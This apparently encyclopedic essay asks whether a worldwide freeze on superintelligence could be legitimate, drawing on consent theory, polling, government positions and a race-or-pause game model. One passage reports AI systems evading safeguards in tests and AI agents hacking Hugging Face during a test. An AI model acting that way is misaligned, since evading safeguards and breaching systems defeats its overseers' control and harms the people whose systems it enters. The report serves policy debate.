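# Could a global technology freeze be legitimate despite dissenting minorities?

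## What is a global technology freeze, and what would make one legitimate?

A global technology freeze is a binding worldwide halt to developing a technology. It binds even the people and states that want to carry on, unlike a company's decision to drop a product or a government's decision to cancel its own weapons programme. Nothing quite like it has been in force. The nearest precedents are the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but those treaties bind only the states that joined them, and they forbid weapons while leaving biology and chemistry open to research. Since 2000, scientists and philosophers have debated a broader halt, at first for genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and more recently for superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

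Any global technology freeze would have opponents, and they might be right about the technology. Even if they were wrong, that alone would not entitle anyone to overrule them. Legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce a rule, and a sensible freeze could lack it.

### Scope, duration and maker

A global technology freeze could be general, covering all invention, or targeted at a single field, such as superintelligence or the engineering of pathogens.

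Freezes also differ in how long they last. They can run for a fixed term, until a stated condition is met, or forever. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas distinguishes delay from restraint, a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. He also describes a conditional halt for AI, which would last until there was overwhelming evidence that people could align it with human values and keep it under control.

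In practice these types overlap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their freeze would be formally permanent but is apparently meant to be conditional. The difference would hardly matter to a seventy-year-old, who would probably not live to see the freeze end. In Bostrom's models, which count only the interests of people now alive, the best choice is mostly either no delay or a delay of less than ten years. Never launching is best only where the initial danger is extreme and safety research makes almost no progress. So someone could vote for a five-year freeze and oppose a permanent one without changing their values.

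Freezes can also differ in who makes them. All states might agree to one, a majority of states or of the world's people might adopt it over the objections of the rest, or a few powers might impose it. Even if all states agreed, there would still be dissenting citizens who thought their government had struck a bad bargain.

### From relinquishment to limited curbs

The modern debate starts with Bill Joy, a computer scientist and cofounder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired (2000), Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction. He rejected escape into space because it would leave most people behind, and defensive shields because they looked at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. That left what he called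 relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's model was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the 1972 treaty. He admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and the military uses could not be cleanly separated from the commercial ones. Inspectors would therefore need unprecedented access, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and he expected "strong resistance". Joy says little about what anyone may do to the people who resist. The hopeful part of the essay depends on a condition, "If we could agree, as a species", and it treats disagreement as an obstacle to overcome, without considering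 whether the objectors have a claim of their own.

Ray Kurzweil, a technologist who shared many of Joy's fears, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He thought the real issue was how broadly to relinquish technology. He considered it neither desirable nor feasible to give up all technology. Giving up whole fields was little better in his view, because nanotechnology would result from countless separate projects to make things smaller, and a ban would push the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building machines that can replicate themselves in a natural environment.

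Whether work would go underground is an empirical question, and Kurzweil gives no example of it happening. The historical cases Maas collects suggest that restraint is more achievable than one might expect. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb was never built. But in nearly all of these cases a government, an agency or a market gave something up voluntarily, sometimes because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, so they are weak evidence about a halt imposed by others. Maas also warns that AI lacks many of the features that made past weapons bans workable.

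In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He nevertheless calls a general freeze "exceedingly unpromising". It would require something close to an end of inventive activity everywhere, which is hardly realistic, and if it succeeded, the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

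Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" to cover both human extinction and any permanent blighting of humanity's potential, so such a catastrophe need not kill anyone. His *Existential Risks* (2002) already listed among the threats a misguided world government, or some other static social order, that permanently stops technological progress, perhaps using surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. A reader who gives little weight to unrealized future potential can reject this half of the verdict, but the point about feasibility still holds. That point is stronger because Bostrom counts ideas, institutions and organizational techniques as technology, so a truly general freeze would forbid people to invent a better way of governing the freeze itself.

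Limited curbs are a different case, and Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Anything that lets people make weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant weakens the barriers to proliferation, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He generalizes this into a principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A targeted freeze is the extreme form of slowing a dangerous technology. Bostrom says this approach gains time but doesn't solve the problem where destruction keeps its advantage over defence indefinitely.

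### Four questions about one freeze

People often confuse four questions about a targeted freeze: whether it is wise, whether it is lawful, whether people accept it, and whether anyone has the right to impose it. Almost any combination of answers is possible. For example, every government might ratify a treaty by the proper procedure even though it rests on a scientific mistake. A great power might use threats to impose a well-judged freeze, violating international law and causing widespread anger.

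Acceptance is the easiest of the four to confuse with legitimacy, partly because social scientists use the same word for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this usage to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when the people living under it believe it is. Surveys can measure this perceived legitimacy, and it matters a lot in practice, because Weber thought that an order people believe in is more stable than one they obey from habit or self-interest. But it doesn't establish who has the right to rule. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons objects that on Weber's view a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its people. The world government in Bostrom's 2002 scenario, which uses mind control, would then count as fully legitimate.

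Simmons is mainly concerned with a different confusion, between justification and legitimacy. To justify an institution is to answer the objections to having it at all, by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than the alternatives. Legitimacy, on his account, is a particular institution's exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to use force if they don't. He compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and good for the town, but it still has no right to enrol you as a customer and send you the bill unless some earlier dealing between you gave it that right. Simmons follows John Locke in thinking that this normally requires consent.

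On Simmons's view, proof that a freeze would make the world safer is a justification for it, but no amount of proof creates a right to impose it on someone who never agreed. Legitimacy on this view is also judged separately for each person, so a freeze could be fully legitimate towards the billions who accepted it and wholly illegitimate towards a dissenter living among them.

Many philosophers deny that the gap between justification and legitimacy is so wide. Immanuel Kant held that people can enjoy their rights only under a shared system of law, so each of us has a duty to accept such law whether or not we want to. John Rawls asked whether reasonable citizens could endorse the essentials of a constitution, and did not require that they had actually done so. On such views, a good enough justification, addressed to everyone, is most of what legitimacy requires. Simmons replies that a state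 can do its job without unanimous membership. If most people take part, a few hermits and pacifists can stay out without much harm to anyone, so he questions why they should be forced to join.

That reply is good for states but doubtful for freezes, where a single abstainer might undo the whole scheme. Simmons writes that if mere nonparticipation by the unwilling would make a scheme unviable, that is an argument that the scheme has no right to coerce them. But he also allows people to stay out of arrangements essential to others' well-being only if the arrangements can succeed without them. These claims may be compatible, since a dissenter whose defection would wreck a freeze that others need may do wrong by defecting without anyone thereby gaining a general right to rule that person. In any case, building a forbidden technology is more than nonparticipation. If it endangers others, it conflicts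 with the duty not to harm them, which Simmons thinks binds everyone with or without a state.

He adds a category that bears on emergencies, consisting of acts that anyone may perform without special authority, such as restraining a would-be rapist or pushing a swimmer away from an overloaded lifeboat. Even a government that lacks both justification and legitimacy may do these things. This category might cover stopping one reckless experiment, but it seems a weak basis for a standing agency that licenses laboratories for decades.

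Philosophers also disagree about what legitimacy includes. For Simmons, it includes a claim to obedience. Others, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separate the right to enforce from the duty to obey. William Edmundson argues that legitimate authority creates a duty to obey only if further conditions hold. Arthur Applbaum argues that legitimate authority leaves people liable to its power, which is different from obliging them to do as it says.

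Suppose it is permissible for a freeze agency to shut a laboratory. If the agency has only a right to enforce the freeze, its inspectors do no wrong in locking the doors, but the researchers may owe it nothing. If they carry on in secret, any wrong they do lies in the danger they create. If they also have a duty to obey, they must stop even when no inspector will ever come. That duty matters more for a freeze than for, say, parking rules. Without it, the agency would have to catch everyone it failed to persuade, and Joy thought that verification would depend on scientists adopting a strong code of ethics and blowing the whistle at personal cost.

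### Why ordinary law is a poor guide

People often live under laws they voted against, and most do not find this outrageous. The comparison fits a global freeze less well, partly because nobody could move somewhere the freeze did not apply. Simmons observes that states already claim virtually all the habitable land on Earth, so nobody can escape states altogether. But people can still choose among them, and a researcher whose country bans a line of work can sometimes pursue it in another. A worldwide freeze would remove that option.

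Laws against burglary are worth having even though some people break them, but a technology freeze may fail if even one person does. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and the American government bans research in nuclear physics in response. The ban could fail if an opponent published the secret, perhaps to show that the ban cannot work. One such person would be enough to defeat a freeze on some technologies, but not on real nuclear weapons, which need kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Only nine states have them, and no private group is thought to have owned one. How much dissent a freeze can survive therefore depends on the technology, particularly on whether it needs anything scarce.

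Finally, legislatures can repeal a bad law, but both developing a technology and freezing it may be hard to reverse. As Bostrom puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent". A freeze with an end date looks more reversible, but the surveillance used to enforce it could become impossible to remove. Lifting the freeze later would also not help people who had died while it was in force. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, and thinks superintelligence might prevent many of them.

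### States and people who say no

Dissenting states and dissenting minorities both stand in the way of a freeze. A dissenting state refuses to join, votes against the freeze or withdraws from it. A dissenting minority consists of people who oppose the freeze but are overruled, whatever their own government decides. These two groups correspond to the two weaknesses that Bostrom finds in the present world order: no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake (some will have strong reasons to refuse to sign), and no state can reliably stop every individual or small group within its borders.

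Bostrom's description of the second weakness does not fit the dissenting minority well. He is chiefly concerned with acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose, and with an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. A typical opponent of a freeze might instead be a patient hoping for a cure, or an engineer who has looked at the same evidence and thinks the danger is overblown. Few people doubt that the police may stop a mass murderer, but it is much less obvious that they may stop the engineer.

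A freeze that is legitimate for states also isn't necessarily legitimate for their citizens. A government may sign a freeze that most of its citizens detest, or refuse one that most of them want. If Simmons is right that authority has to be earned from each person separately, a government's signature binds its citizens only as far as it already had authority over them. He thinks no existing state has that authority over even a majority of its subjects.

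## Who supports a freeze today, and who rejects it?

Superintelligence is the technology that people now seriously propose to freeze. The best-known proposal is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once there was "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). They may not all have meant the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart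 Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The signatories give no percentage for "strong public buy-in", and they don't say whose public has to agree. If every country's public must agree, any one of them could keep the prohibition in force, but if a world majority is enough, superintelligence could be allowed over Americans' objections. The demand is also lopsided, since it requires public agreement to end the prohibition but not to begin it. FLI's answer, from its co-founder Anthony Aguirre, is that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", whereas FLI had asked.

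### What Americans have told pollsters

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers the institute's survey of 2,000 adults in the United States, which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. According to Hardin, 5 per cent supported the present course of unregulated development, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

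In the Future of Life Institute (FLI) poll, the figure that bears on a freeze is the 64 per cent who backed the conditional ban on superintelligence. About 720 of the 2,000 respondents did not choose that answer. FLI's analysis (2025) also reports that nearly three-quarters of adults support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, which is still development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37 per cent of the sample must have backed both robust regulation and the ban. They may have wanted regulation for ordinary AI and a halt for superintelligence, which are compatible positions. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want their country to get there first under some rules.

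A year later, Americans were no keener on a complete stop. In a September 2026 poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that same month that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Some of those voters might accept a government project, so even this result does not show majority support for a freeze.

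### What other countries have been asked

There is much less evidence from outside the United States, and most of it concerns other questions. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in a Gallup poll of 37 countries, positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34. This is weak evidence that people would oppose a freeze on superintelligence, since many of the Statement's own signatories are enthusiastic about AI for medicine and science.

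Other surveys measure whom people trust on AI, which matters for who could run a freeze. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) describes a Pew survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. In many of those countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, people trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI responsibly. By contrast, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries in which most respondents saw China as ahead on capability, but China trailed on trust. The pollsters used different countries and questions, so both results may be right. A freeze run mainly by either Washington or Beijing would face distrust from many people at the start.

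No pollster seems to have asked representative samples in China or India about a binding worldwide freeze, though the two countries together hold about a third of the world's people. Polls of adults also leave out children, who would live with the result longest. No one seems to have separately polled the people a freeze might hurt most, such as patients whose diseases faster research might cure.

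### What an answer to a pollster is worth

The proposition that 64 per cent of Americans accepted, as FLI reports it, does not mention any drawbacks, how long the freeze would last or how to deal with a country that carries on. Each omission probably makes it easier to agree, and the polls cannot distinguish between supporters who want different things. An engineer who expects scientists to solve the safety problem by next spring can accept the proposition as a few months' wait, while someone who expects them never to solve it can accept it as a permanent ban. A respondent might also want the United States to stop only if China does, or might want a halt but not if it required inspectors in foreign laboratories or a war.

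Campaigners and researchers also sometimes treat a belief that AI is dangerous as support for a freeze. The philosopher Edward Roussel and six co-authors say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64 per cent. In that poll, from May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. People can believe that and still oppose a freeze, just as they can think cars are dangerous and oppose a ban on driving.

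If a better poll stated the costs and found the same majority, it would show that people approve of the policy. It would not show even that they consider a freeze legitimate, because nobody has asked them whether a world body has the right to impose one. Approval also falls well short of consent. A person who tells a pollster that a freeze is a good idea has not agreed to obey one, was not told that the answer would bind anybody, and may change their mind next week. The 2,000 respondents also cannot consent for everyone else, and no survey can settle whether a majority may bind the rest.

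### Where governments stand

Most governments that have spoken out want oversight. The leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. The original list did not include the United States, China, India, Japan, Britain or France.

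The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The power to convene states is the closest their proposals come to a freeze, but it would only allow the institution to call a meeting.

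The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, is weaker still. The Next Web reported that month that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but had set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign it either.

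The United States and China seem to have different reasons for staying out. At the UN General Assembly in September, Donald Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) also quotes him refusing to "stifle growth" of something he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that there were no grounds for pausing development or for limiting it through new global structures, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. China, by contrast, called for shared global governance at the same meeting, as The News International's *UN security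 council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) notes. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, though neither position amounts to agreeing to stop.

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, describes the American position as isolated. This is true on oversight but not on a halt, because the leaders who signed the September appeal did not ask for a halt either.

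The heads of several AI companies have backed a slowdown. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", slowing down until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and how Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea without helping to fill in the details. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei said he was against a general pause, so his call for a slowdown is not support for a freeze.

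Most demands for a halt come from outside government and industry, and they vary in scope. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a moratorium on all frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want agreed limits rather than a general halt. FLI has asked governments for something narrower than its own Statement. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wants licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants a treaty banning superintelligence altogether, and argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*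 (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

### Would a freeze serve a state's own interest?

If Miotti is right, governments that refuse a freeze are mistaken about their own interests, and better information might persuade them without coercion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test that idea with game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Two of the seven authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, are affiliated with FLI.) They argue, more cautiously than Miotti, that a moratorium can be in a state's interest if the state thinks losing control would be bad enough.

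In the game, a leading state and a lagging state each choose to race or to pause, and one of them then wins. A winner that paused is certain to have a safe superintelligence, while one that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, in which case both states lose an amount C. If the outcome is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore does as well as the winner when W = 0 and gets nothing when W = 1. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning, and the improvement is larger when technological uncertainty, σ, is lower.

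A state whose rival is pausing does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

where r is the risk from racing (0.15) and q is the state's chance of losing if both pause.

If two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance to about 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. That value falls below 0.5 once C passes about 1.6, so neither state gains by breaking a shared pause if both put C above that level.

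Pausing while the other side races is much harder to justify, and requires a C of about 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both states race. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one happens depends on whether the states trust each other.

Inequality between competitors changes which of them dissents. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, it will match a rival's pause however small C is, but the laggard will do so only if C is at least 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the case where the leader pauses and the laggard races "Subversion". The present situation looks closer to the reverse, because American companies build the strongest models and the American government is the most vocal in refusing a freeze.

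One explanation is that Washington doesn't believe the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. Roussel and colleagues take that figure from surveys of AI researchers, apply it to both states, and vary only C, the harm a catastrophe would do. But dissenters often doubt the probability. Trump compared warnings about AI to failed predictions about global warming. If the risk in the example of the equal states is cut to 1 per cent and every other number stays the same, including the speed gained by racing, C must reach about 38 before a shared pause holds. A government that takes human extinction seriously might well put C higher than that, but one that expects a recoverable accident would not.

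A bigger problem is that a "pause" in this model is hardly a freeze. One of the two states still ends up with superintelligence that is certain to be safe, and the delay carries no penalty. Given these payoffs, both states always do better by pausing together than by racing together, even if a catastrophe would do no harm. A real freeze would postpone superintelligence, perhaps forever, and Bostrom measures the harm of that kind of delay in lives. The model also leaves out the option of developing more slowly, which many company heads and much of the American public say they want. Roussel and colleagues concede this, and expect that slower development would be rational only in narrow circumstances. They also expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, and acknowledge that real governments answer to factions and election cycles.

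### Would dissent shrink as the danger grows?

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger as serious, and that a stable moratorium may be nearer than people assume. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the Bletchley Declaration that November, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and the safety institutes that followed.

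Public worry does seem to have grown. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll who were concerned about human survival. The pollsters worded their questions differently, which may explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it. Yet the American government moved the other way over the same period, from Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety to Trump's speech at the UN, and it still does not support a freeze.

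Incidents may increase support for a freeze more than arguments do. The leaders who signed the September appeal cited AI systems that had evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real-world systems. Aguirre mentions an incident from that summer, in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running. The leaders requested testing and a possible new institution. A worse incident might lead to requests for a halt, but so far the evidence shows only that visible danger increases support for oversight.

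Fear alone may not settle the matter, because C measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning, and the abilities that make a system dangerous also make it valuable. If a new model could design both weapons and cures, a government might raise its estimates of both, leaving C roughly unchanged.

Some people reject a freeze without thinking the danger is low. A patient who will die within two years without a new treatment may accept a risk that a healthy thirty-year-old would not, and a libertarian may believe the warnings but deny that any world body has the right to act on them. These people would still object if every government joined a freeze out of self-interest.

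## Could a freeze rest on the consent of everyone it binds?

Because the dying patient and the libertarian dissent, a freeze cannot be justified by the simplest argument, that everyone it binds has agreed to it. Actual consent is agreement that a person or state has given, openly or by conduct. A freeze lacks the actual consent of anyone who refuses it, even if billions of others agree.

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) calls the consent of every individual "next to impossible ever to be had", because people fall ill, are busy and have conflicting opinions and interests. Locke's solution is for everyone to agree once, to form a community, and for the majority to decide after that. But the people of the world have never formed such a community, so a freeze could not get its authority from one.

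### If everyone had to vote yes

Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that without unanimity, a state has no authority over the people who were outvoted. He defined authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, so a thief with a gun has power over you but no authority. Autonomy means acting only on laws you have given yourself after working out what is right. An autonomous person may do what an official says, but never merely because the official says it.

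Wolff finds only one arrangement that reconciles authority with individual autonomy, unanimous direct democracy, in which everyone votes on every law and a single negative vote defeats it. Each person then obeys only laws they have willed, though they need not approve of every later application. If all members of a community vote for a scheme of compulsory arbitration, it has authority even over a member who loses a case. Likewise, a freeze agency could have authority over a researcher whose laboratory it closed, provided the researcher had voted for its rules. Wolff thinks unanimity can last where people share an all-absorbing ideal, or where each of them gains more by cooperating than by leaving, but neither condition is likely to hold among eight billion people.

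If Wolff is right, no freeze could have authority over anyone who voted against it, but the same is true of any ordinary law, so his argument gives opponents no special objection to a freeze. In his view, people must either treat every government as non-legitimate or give up their autonomy to whichever government seems best.

He does accept that people can have good reasons to comply with commands that lack authority. A passenger on a sinking ship may follow the captain's orders because confusion would be dangerous, and would follow another passenger's orders for the same reason. A freeze agency might settle for that kind of compliance. But someone who thinks the danger of superintelligence is overblown doesn't believe the ship is sinking, so this reason won't persuade them to comply.

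### Consent by staying put

Locke held that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws for as long as they use it, whether they own land, lodge for a week or just travel on the highway. By that standard, everyone would consent to a global freeze just by being on Earth.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, because he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Hume added that tacit consent is possible only where people think the matter depends on their choice.

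Locke allowed people who had consented only tacitly to give up their land and join another commonwealth, or start a new one in an empty place. Hume's peasant couldn't afford to leave, but a rich merchant who spoke good French could. Under a worldwide freeze, even the merchant couldn't escape by moving. The best case of tacit consent Hume could find was a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws beforehand, but no one could come under a worldwide freeze that way, because there would be nowhere outside it to come from.

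A narrower kind of consent might still be possible. Suppose chip makers sold their most advanced processors only to buyers who agreed to observe the freeze and admit inspectors. Those buyers would know the terms and accept them, like Hume's foreigner, and most people could decline without losing anything because they have no use for large numbers of these processors. This would secure the agreement of many of the companies best able to break the freeze, but not of a state that made its own chips. A company whose whole business is training AI might also have to close if it refused the terms, which makes its position more like that of the man on the ship.

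### What reasonable people would agree to

Hypothetical consent is agreement that reasonable people would give under specified fair conditions, so a person's actual refusal does not defeat it. Writers can easily shift between this and actual consent. Nicole Hassoun's *Globalization and Global Justice* (2012) makes a contract argument for the rights of the world's poor. Peter Stone finds that it draws on actual consent, hypothetical consent and democratic theory, and that it relies on the ambiguity of the word "consent".

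In Immanuel Kant's version, a law need only be one that a whole people could possibly agree to. He thought subjects could not call a war tax unjust merely because they considered the war unnecessary, since it might be necessary. A tax that spared some landowners and burdened others of the same class would fail the test. A freeze could pass even if an engineer objected that the danger was overblown, but not if it exempted the great powers' laboratories. The test is easy to pass, however, and a decision to continue developing the technology might pass it too. Kant also meant the test for legislators who already had authority, and there is no world legislature.

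John Rawls asked what principles imaginary representatives would choose if they didn't know their own wealth, talents, religion or generation. He called this the original position, and later used it again for representatives of whole peoples, who decide how their societies should deal with each other.

The best contract argument for a freeze starts from this ignorance. A representative who might turn out to be anyone has to weigh a catastrophe that kills everybody against a delay that kills some. Rawls recommended comparing the worst position under each option, but that gives no clear answer here. The worst position under a freeze may be that of a patient who dies waiting for a cure, and without a freeze, a catastrophe would kill the same patient at most a few years sooner.

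The argument works better if representatives assume an equal chance of being any person now alive, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed and Rawls did not. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people die in five years, or just under 4 per cent of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths from the first day. A representative who only wanted to survive would still accept a five-year freeze if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 4 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a cut of 0.4 points would be enough. This calculation counts all deaths equally, although extinction would take far more years from a child than delay takes from an eighty-year-old. Correcting for this would favour the freeze further.

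The best counterargument is that nobody can establish those percentage points to everyone's satisfaction. Rawls's idea of public reason requires a state to justify coercion with evidence that all reasonable citizens can accept. On a strict reading, a forecast that divides competent researchers doesn't qualify. A developer's assurance of safety doesn't qualify either, but supporters of the freeze are the ones who must justify coercion, so a stalemate counts against them. They can answer that people may accept the same rule for different reasons, as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice presumably did when they signed the Statement on Superintelligence. But that doesn't justify the freeze to people who reject it altogether.

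Some versions of hypothetical consent try to remove the disagreement by supposing that everyone is fully informed. Fully informed people would know whether superintelligence was going to be safe, and would vote accordingly. But whoever runs the thought experiment doesn't know this, so they have to use their own forecast to decide how those people would vote.

Representatives choosing a ban would also have to choose its enforcer. They might well fear an agency that could search any laboratory and that nobody could vote out. Each further year of delay would also raise the share of lives lost by as much as three-quarters of a percentage point. They could reasonably insist on equal application and a reliable end date, so the contract argument supports a short, targeted freeze much better than a permanent one.

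### Does public reason work for the whole world?

Philosophers have debated much the same problem about world government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, some supporters see a world state as the definitive solution to weapons of mass destruction, pandemics and climate change. Attila Tanyi, introducing a journal issue on the subject, sorts the objections into claims that it is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. A freeze might need less than a world state. In the same issue, Eva Erman argues that global democracy requires a supranational legislature and perhaps courts, but not necessarily a world executive.

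*Global Public Reason, Diversity, and Consent*, by the philosopher Samuel Director (2019), makes the most direct case against consent, arguing that neither hypothetical nor actual consent could justify a global state. For hypothetical consent to bind real people, Director says, the imaginary people who give it must resemble them, yet differ from them enough to agree. This may be possible within one country, where beliefs are fairly similar. To show the difficulty globally, he asks the reader to imagine five people looking for common principles of justice, among them a Muslim from Saudi Arabia, an atheist from France and a Buddhist from Tibet. They would have to set aside so many of their beliefs that their agreement would mean nothing to the people they represent. He borrows David Enoch's comparison that hypothetical consent is about as useful as hypothetical water is to someone dying of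 thirst.

Director argues that actual consent fails too. Nobody can ask billions of people, so representatives would have to consent for them, and only elected ones can. On figures from 2007, this would exclude 85 of 192 countries, or 44 per cent. Those countries would still be bound by the principles but would have little reason to obey them. He concludes that such a state would not last.

Director's objection to hypothetical consent is weaker against a targeted freeze than against a world state. The five people in his example can agree that they would rather not be killed by a machine without agreeing about God or justice, and nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention despite deep differences over religion and government. Director expects principles that everyone could accept to be too general to guide action, but a ban on training AI systems above a stated size would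 be quite specific. His objection still applies to people who doubt the danger. The consent of an imaginary sceptic who has come to believe in the danger can't stand in for the real sceptic's consent, just as the consent of an imaginary Muslim without Islam can't stand in for a real Muslim's.

His point about exclusion is stronger against a freeze. A world state might survive the hostility of a few members, but a freeze on superintelligence that left out China would probably fail.

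Torbjörn Tännsjö, who worries mainly about climate change, would not wait for consent. As Tanyi describes it, he wants the UN Security Council to stage a coup and set up a global despotism that could gradually become democratic. People might come to accept such a regime, but that would do little to show it was legitimate. Hume argued that subjects of a conqueror's family eventually consent to its rule because they think long possession has given it a right to govern, so their consent cannot be the source of that right.

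### The price of unanimity

Even someone who values consent highly might not want to require it from everyone. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) describe a trade-off between the harm a person expects from decisions that other people make against their interests and the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as a decision requires more people's agreement, and reaches zero when it requires everyone's. The time and effort rise steeply near unanimity. The best rule requires agreement from the number of members that minimizes the sum of the two.

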